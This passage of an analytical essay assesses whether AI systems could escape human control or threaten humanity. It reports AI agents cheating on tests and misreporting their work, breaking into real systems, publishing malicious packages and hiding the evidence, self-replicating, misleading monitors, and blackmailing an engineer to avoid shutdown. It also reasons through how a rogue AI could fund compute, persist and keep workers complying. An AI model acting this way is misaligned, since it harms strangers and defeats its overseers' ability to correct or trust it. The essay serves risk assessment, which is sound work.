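Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it has an even chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers another problem, so the horizon does reflect some ability to self-correct.

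If β is 1 for simplicity, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours should succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A thousand 24-minute steps make a 400-hour task. If errors were independent and never repaired, the agent would finish that task 0.004% of the time, but the curve predicts 9%.

The difference may arise because agents repair some of their errors, or because their failures are concentrated in particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed. It would have needed a different approach, which is a harder kind of self-correction than fixing a slip.

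In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the length will grow about tenfold in a year, to around ten working weeks by late 2027.

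The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that set. The new set can measure longer horizons, but most of its human completion times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty in human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

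The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't account for the recent growth, which is all in longer tasks.

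According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An agent that passes a test without doing the work hasn't corrected its errors, and a later step that relied on the work would fail.

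### When nobody can check the answer automatically

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark. For its November update, METR also asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rated the designs from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

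Results from ordinary work are also mixed. According to OpenAI's figures on how its own researchers use agents, the agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of the time at complex coding for the software that runs finished models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

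Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

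Naam is right that tests with clearly defined tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, but his figures probably understate what a determined system could do. Staff sometimes delegate tasks that are badly explained or impossible, and failing one of those is weak evidence about the agent's ability. He also had no comparable data from Anthropic. METR's figures have the opposite bias, because its tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria.

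The gap makes sense if self-correction depends on feedback. When a program crashes, its author knows at once that something is wrong. An agent that has chosen a poor research direction, or misjudged how a government will respond to a threat, may not find out for months. Training also favors tasks with clear feedback, because it is easier to reward a model for answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

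An AI system acting against people would therefore probably correct its errors best in the digital parts of its plan, such as breaking into a computer, where an attempt either works or doesn't. Keeping a group of human helpers together for several years is much more like the work that agents still do badly. Opus 5.5's progress suggests that this weakness may not last, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast agents are improving.

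### Continuing a task and moving to new computers

An AI system has to keep running long enough to fix its errors. This persistence has four parts: continuing a task over time, running on new computers, obtaining money and computing power, and maintaining hardware and an electricity supply without people.

The evidence is strongest that AI agents can continue a task on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities and judge the results. Agents can also continue a task in ways people don't want. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.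 AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so the agents persisted in the task but did not withstand an attempt to stop them.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI had already built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights off the computers that store them, setting the model up on other computers, and staying there for long periods. They used it to test five leading models in 2025. None posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

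Later tests combined the components. In May 2026 the research group Palisade told agents to copy themselves onto other machines, and according to the website Live in the Future, they succeeded 81% of the time. The conditions were very favourable, because the target machines had suitable chips and security flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, and nobody reviewed the agents' commands. This is good evidence that an agent can complete the whole sequence, but not that it could do so against defended machines it had to find itself.

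AI models might not need a data centre to copy themselves. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

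Errors can also build up across the steps of replication, but replication tolerates failure better than a single long plan does because a failed attempt to copy usually leaves the original running. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have about a 99.4% chance of producing at least one copy. The same calculation applied to the survival of at least one of humanity's hundred refuges in the earlier example.

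The copies last only if they replicate faster than people remove them. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days, which is slow for malicious software. Suppose each copy makes another every three days on average. If people find and delete a typical copy after two days, it leaves fewer than one successor and the population dies out. If they take six days, it leaves two and the population grows. A replicator with no central computer to switch off would be hard to eradicate, but a small model spread over television boxes would be far less capable than the systems in most extinction scenarios.

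### Paying for computing power

To keep a large model running outside its developer's control, an AI system would need expensive chips, which it would have to pay for, steal or persuade somebody to supply. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. A rogue system using that much would need about $8.4 million a year.

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems can keep themselves running than about whether they can copy themselves. RepliBench tested obtaining resources as one of four abilities, and models' success at some components shows that the idea is plausible. But completing a component in a test is much easier than earning a steady income while banks, cloud companies and police try to cut the system off. Running a business also involves customers and suppliers, whose reactions can't be scored automatically. Palisade's agents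 didn't have to earn anything, because the machines they copied themselves onto already had the chips they needed.

An AI system could partly replace income with theft by running on hijacked devices, such as television boxes, whose owners pay for the electricity. This helps a small model much more than a large one, because large models need expensive data-centre chips, and data centres have staff who notice unauthorised use.

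### Power stations and spare parts

Chips can last for years without repair. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after a decade. Failures of electricity, cooling or network connections are much more likely to stop the site. Suppose each of the three has a 5% chance per week of a fault that shuts the site down until someone fixes it. The chance of getting through a year without a shutdown is 0.95^(3×52), or about 0.03%. A system with 1,000 such sites would have about a 28% chance that at least one was still running after a year, provided the faults were independent, which they wouldn't be if all the sites depended on the same grid.

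To run for decades, then, an AI system would need machines that can make repairs. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what might happen if robots came under the control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving cars and drones, and their numbers are rising. The RAND researchers think somebody could plausibly create a generally capable robot soon, but they say many problems must be solved before AI models for robots are practical.

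Vermeer and colleagues worry most that an attacker could take over robots that people had already bought, perhaps through a single software update. An AI system could then act physically without building its own robots, but most of today's robots could do little to maintain a power station, since a delivery drone, for example, can't replace a transformer. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for specialised jobs, which would also make it harder for an AI system to assemble a workforce that could do everything.

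The evidence that AI systems could keep running without people is weakest for hardware maintenance. A useful demonstration would have to include unplanned repairs and the supply of parts, because a robot that changes worn-out pumps still depends on the people who make the pumps. No robot workforce has come close to running a full supply chain, from mines to chip factories, by itself.

### Results that would change the assessment

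| Part of persistence | Result that should increase concern | Result that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a task | Agents finish open-ended projects lasting months, with no human correction | The length of task they can finish in ordinary work stops growing while scores on clean tests keep rising |
| Running on new computers | Agents copy themselves between well-defended machines they found themselves, and survive efforts to remove them | Routine security updates stop nearly every attempt by the strongest models |
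| Money and computing power | An agent that starts with nothing pays for its own computing for a year | Banks and cloud companies reliably detect and refuse such agents |
| Hardware and electricity | Robots run a power station and a data centre for a year, including unexpected repairs, with nobody on site | Robots become cheap and common but still need people for most unexpected repairs |

A test showing that an AI system can copy itself would matter most for loss of control, because people might be unable to switch the system off. It would matter less for extinction, because the copies would still run on electricity that people supply. A power station run by robots would be stronger evidence that an AI system could keep running if the people who maintain it died.

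### Keeping people at work

An AI system that still needed people could be a threat if it could keep them working, and it might not have to force them. An engineer at a power station doesn't know which customers are data centres, and she has good reasons to keep the electricity on, because hospitals and water pumps use it too. If she cut the power to stop the AI, she would cut off the hospitals as well. An AI with money could also pay its workers, many of whom might never learn who employed them.

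Coercion has worked on skilled workers before. Dutch railway staff kept the trains running for more than four years under German occupation, including trains that carried Jews towards the death camps. They went on strike only in September 1944, when the government in exile asked them to and Allied armies were close. The Germans then brought in their own railwaymen and kept the most important military trains moving. The Germans' dependence on Dutch railway workers gave those workers less power than one might expect.

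Workers have to act together to use such power. Suppose an AI system runs on 50 sites and needs any ten of them, so workers must shut down at least 41 to stop it. If the workers at each site independently have a 50% chance of joining the strike, the strike has about a three-in-a-million chance of succeeding. If that 50% rises to 90%, the strike succeeds about 98% of the time. Real strikes spread from one workplace to another, which helps the workers, but an AI that controlled their communications could make it hard for them to know whether anyone else had stopped working.

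People could also become less able to maintain infrastructure themselves as AI systems become able to run it alone. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over much of the maintenance, there may be too few trained people left to restore infrastructure after an attack. If 5% of the remaining skilled technicians retired each year and nobody trained replacements, about 36% would be left after 20 years.

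People's loss of control would not be permanent as long as enough workers could still shut the AI system down together. The loss would therefore not yet be an existential catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition. It could become one without any further attack if robots learned to do the repairs before the workers organised.

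## Must a system be disposed to act against people to count as a threat?

A second dispute is over whether a system that could end humanity but has no tendency to do so is an existential threat. This dispute is partly about what should count as a threat, whereas the dispute over whether AI could outlast people is mostly about facts that further tests could settle.

One of the RAND team's requirements for a threat is that the system has human extinction as an objective. Critch and Krueger think indifference is enough, since people could die as a side effect of the system pursuing something else. Shevlane and colleagues would classify a model by its capabilities alone, and assume that somebody might misuse it or that its goals might be wrong.

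### One system with three dispositions

A hypothetical AI system runs mines, steelworks and fusion power stations, with robots that repair one another. It plans better than any government, and nobody can shut it down by force. Its makers might have ended up with any of three equally capable versions: a hostile one that tries to kill everyone, an indifferent one that tries to make as much steel as possible, or an obedient one that does whatever its owner asks and stops when told to.

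| Version | If a threat must aim at extinction | If indifference is enough | If disposition doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Indifferent | Not a threat | Threat | Threat |
| Obedient | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |

RAND's answer is least convincing for the indifferent version. Suppose that version starts by using as much energy as humanity does now, about 20 terawatts, and doubles its use every five years. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which after about 46 years would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Astronomers expect the sun to brighten by a similar amount in about a billion years, making the Earth uninhabitable. The steelworks would cause that much extra heating within a lifetime, without having anyone's death as an objective.

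The RAND team requires a system to aim at extinction because extinction takes a long series of difficult steps, and something would have to keep pursuing it. But a system with the goal of making steel could be just as persistent, and the theory of power-seeking explains why it might remove anyone who tried to close the furnaces.

RAND's requirement makes more sense for catastrophes that leave survivors. If the steelworks stopped growing when 80,000 people were left, the indifferent version would have no reason to look for them, but the hostile version would. A hostile aim is therefore necessary if the system has to hunt people down, but not if the whole planet becomes unlivable, as the human fragility argument predicts. Even then, the system would have to be almost completely indifferent to people if Redwood Research is right that a powerful AI could spare them by giving up very little.

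The obedient system is only as safe as the person who controls it. If its owner dies and an heir asks for permanent rule over everyone else, the system establishes that rule. People already try to use AI for hostile ends on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over about eight months, including cyberattacks, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse.

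Training can also change a system's disposition. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by cheating. It then ran a simulated test based on an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. The attack was deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

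These are good reasons to base a warning level on capability alone, but weaker reasons to say that disposition makes no difference to whether a system is a threat. Whether the heir can supply a murderous aim depends on whether the system would refuse, and a tendency to refuse is a disposition. A rule that ignores disposition also puts surgeons in the same class as poisoners, since both could kill a patient. Hospitals trust surgeons because they have long experience of how surgeons behave, but there is much less evidence of that kind about AI.

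### Four break-ins during hacking tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. Each exercise gave a model a fictional story, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattack.

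Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and altered some records.

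The other two models showed more restraint. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but withdrew when it recognised the system was real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault kept it running and the model eventually broke into somebody else's system.

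In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the internet was part of a simulation. Anthropic no longer accepts that explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in its written reasoning only about 1% of the time.

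The researchers also reran the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up on publishing only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when doing so could cause harm. It did not consider them hostile, because they were still trying to solve the exercises it had given them. It found no other goals, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

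That last finding doesn't extend to every test of Claude. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, relays AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and then tried to hide the evidence. The agent also created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer, and hacked the maintainer's email. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and says that the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

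A model can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, run on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed.

The four break-ins are evidence that an AI system can harm strangers without aiming to. The harm was tiny compared with extinction, but the indifferent steelworks would be dangerous for the same reason, since it would continue its task however much that harmed people.

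### Doing well because of the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to investigate Cotra's worry that a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

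The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For their main test of honesty, they made two copies of an early version and two of a late one, and trained each copy on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second said the reverse.

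Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, on four versions of the model and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

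The study covers only one training run of one family of models, and most of its tasks were short. Because the versions had no safety training, 87% is not an estimate for any model OpenAI sells. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Some difference between the documents about the grader and those about OpenAI's leadership could have favoured the grader, but would not explain why the effect grew between the early and late versions.

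Reward-seeking makes good test results harder to interpret. Suppose half of all models share their developers' goals and half only try to please graders, and that both groups pass 99% of ordinary honesty tests. A model that passes a thousand of these tests is still equally likely to belong to either group. Now suppose that in a different test the grader's wishes conflict with the developers', and that 90% of the models that share their developers' goals pass but only 20% of the grader-pleasers do. Passing this test once raises the chance that a model shares its developers' goals from 50% to about 82%.

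### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that training can improve a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. It examines fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, reduced it to almost zero, even though they were quite unlike the test, where the model itself had to act. The model trained on these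 conversations also did better in a broader audit.

By contrast, training the model simply to behave well in situations like the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Earlier training also affects a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

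Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on giving advice, which come from a few kinds of test on older models. They show that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues credit their methods with helping to improve Claude models since Opus 4.5, but Mythos 5, a later model, still behaved recklessly in an unfamiliar situation.

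Part of the explanation may be a choice Anthropic made during development. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment. A developer can therefore know of a way to improve a model's disposition and still not use it, because the benefit is uncertain and the loss of usability is easier to see.

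### From today's models to much more capable ones

Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots". Anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die.

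*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, gives some of the numbers behind the warning. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they don't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply a more than 30% chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence built within the year.

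Field says his main concern is that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. The study of o3 supports this. Christiano told Patel that better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat would help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

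A sceptic could accept all of these findings and reach a milder conclusion. In the four break-ins, the models were following instructions to hack something. Nobody had told them where to stop, and they had internet access only because of a human error. Anthropic thinks that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that current training methods can probably correct the particular faults it found.

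There are also signs of improvement. In simulated tests based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the models Anthropic compared, so greater ability doesn't always bring a worse disposition. These rates are probably higher than in normal use because the automated tester was trying to make the models misbehave. The newer models also did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

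The sceptic is right that none of this shows a current model trying to take over the world. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent. Bad behaviour in a weak model proves that current training can produce it, but good behaviour proves much less about a stronger model, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with the example of Bob, the mock dictator.

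The studies support Christiano's claim that rewarding high scores can produce the wrong disposition, but they don't measure how soon superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to seek control. His figures for both, including his three-year forecast, remain one expert's judgement.

### Evidence that would justify trusting a capable system

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited. That reason wouldn't apply to a system capable of ending humanity. To keep such a system from being classified as an existential threat, its developer would have to show that its disposition was good enough to rely on.

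Besides having a clean record on ordinary tests, the system would have to behave as intended when it had reason to believe that its grader wanted the opposite or that nobody was watching, and keep doing so through long tasks. Anthropic found that in reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

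Even very large tests leave some risk that a system will act against people. If a system never fails in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a system would act against people in fewer than one in a million opportunities, they would need about three million trials without a failure. The result would also hold only if the system treated the trials as real opportunities to seize power.

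Evidence from inside the system could help fill this gap. Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

A record of successful predictions would be more persuasive than any single test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. But if developers predicted how each new model would behave in situations unlike its training, and outside testers found them right for several generations even as the models became much more capable, people would have some reason to trust the prediction for the next model. They would have less reason if that model's abilities were a large jump beyond anything tested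 before.

The developer would also have to protect the system's disposition from change. If thieves could copy the obedient steelworks system and retrain it, evidence about the original would be a poor guide to the copy's behavior. The same applies when the developer retrains the system or gives someone else control of it. A good disposition could therefore justify an exemption only for a particular version, with secure weights and known limits on who can direct it. No developer has yet published evidence that would meet this standard for a system capable of ending humanity.
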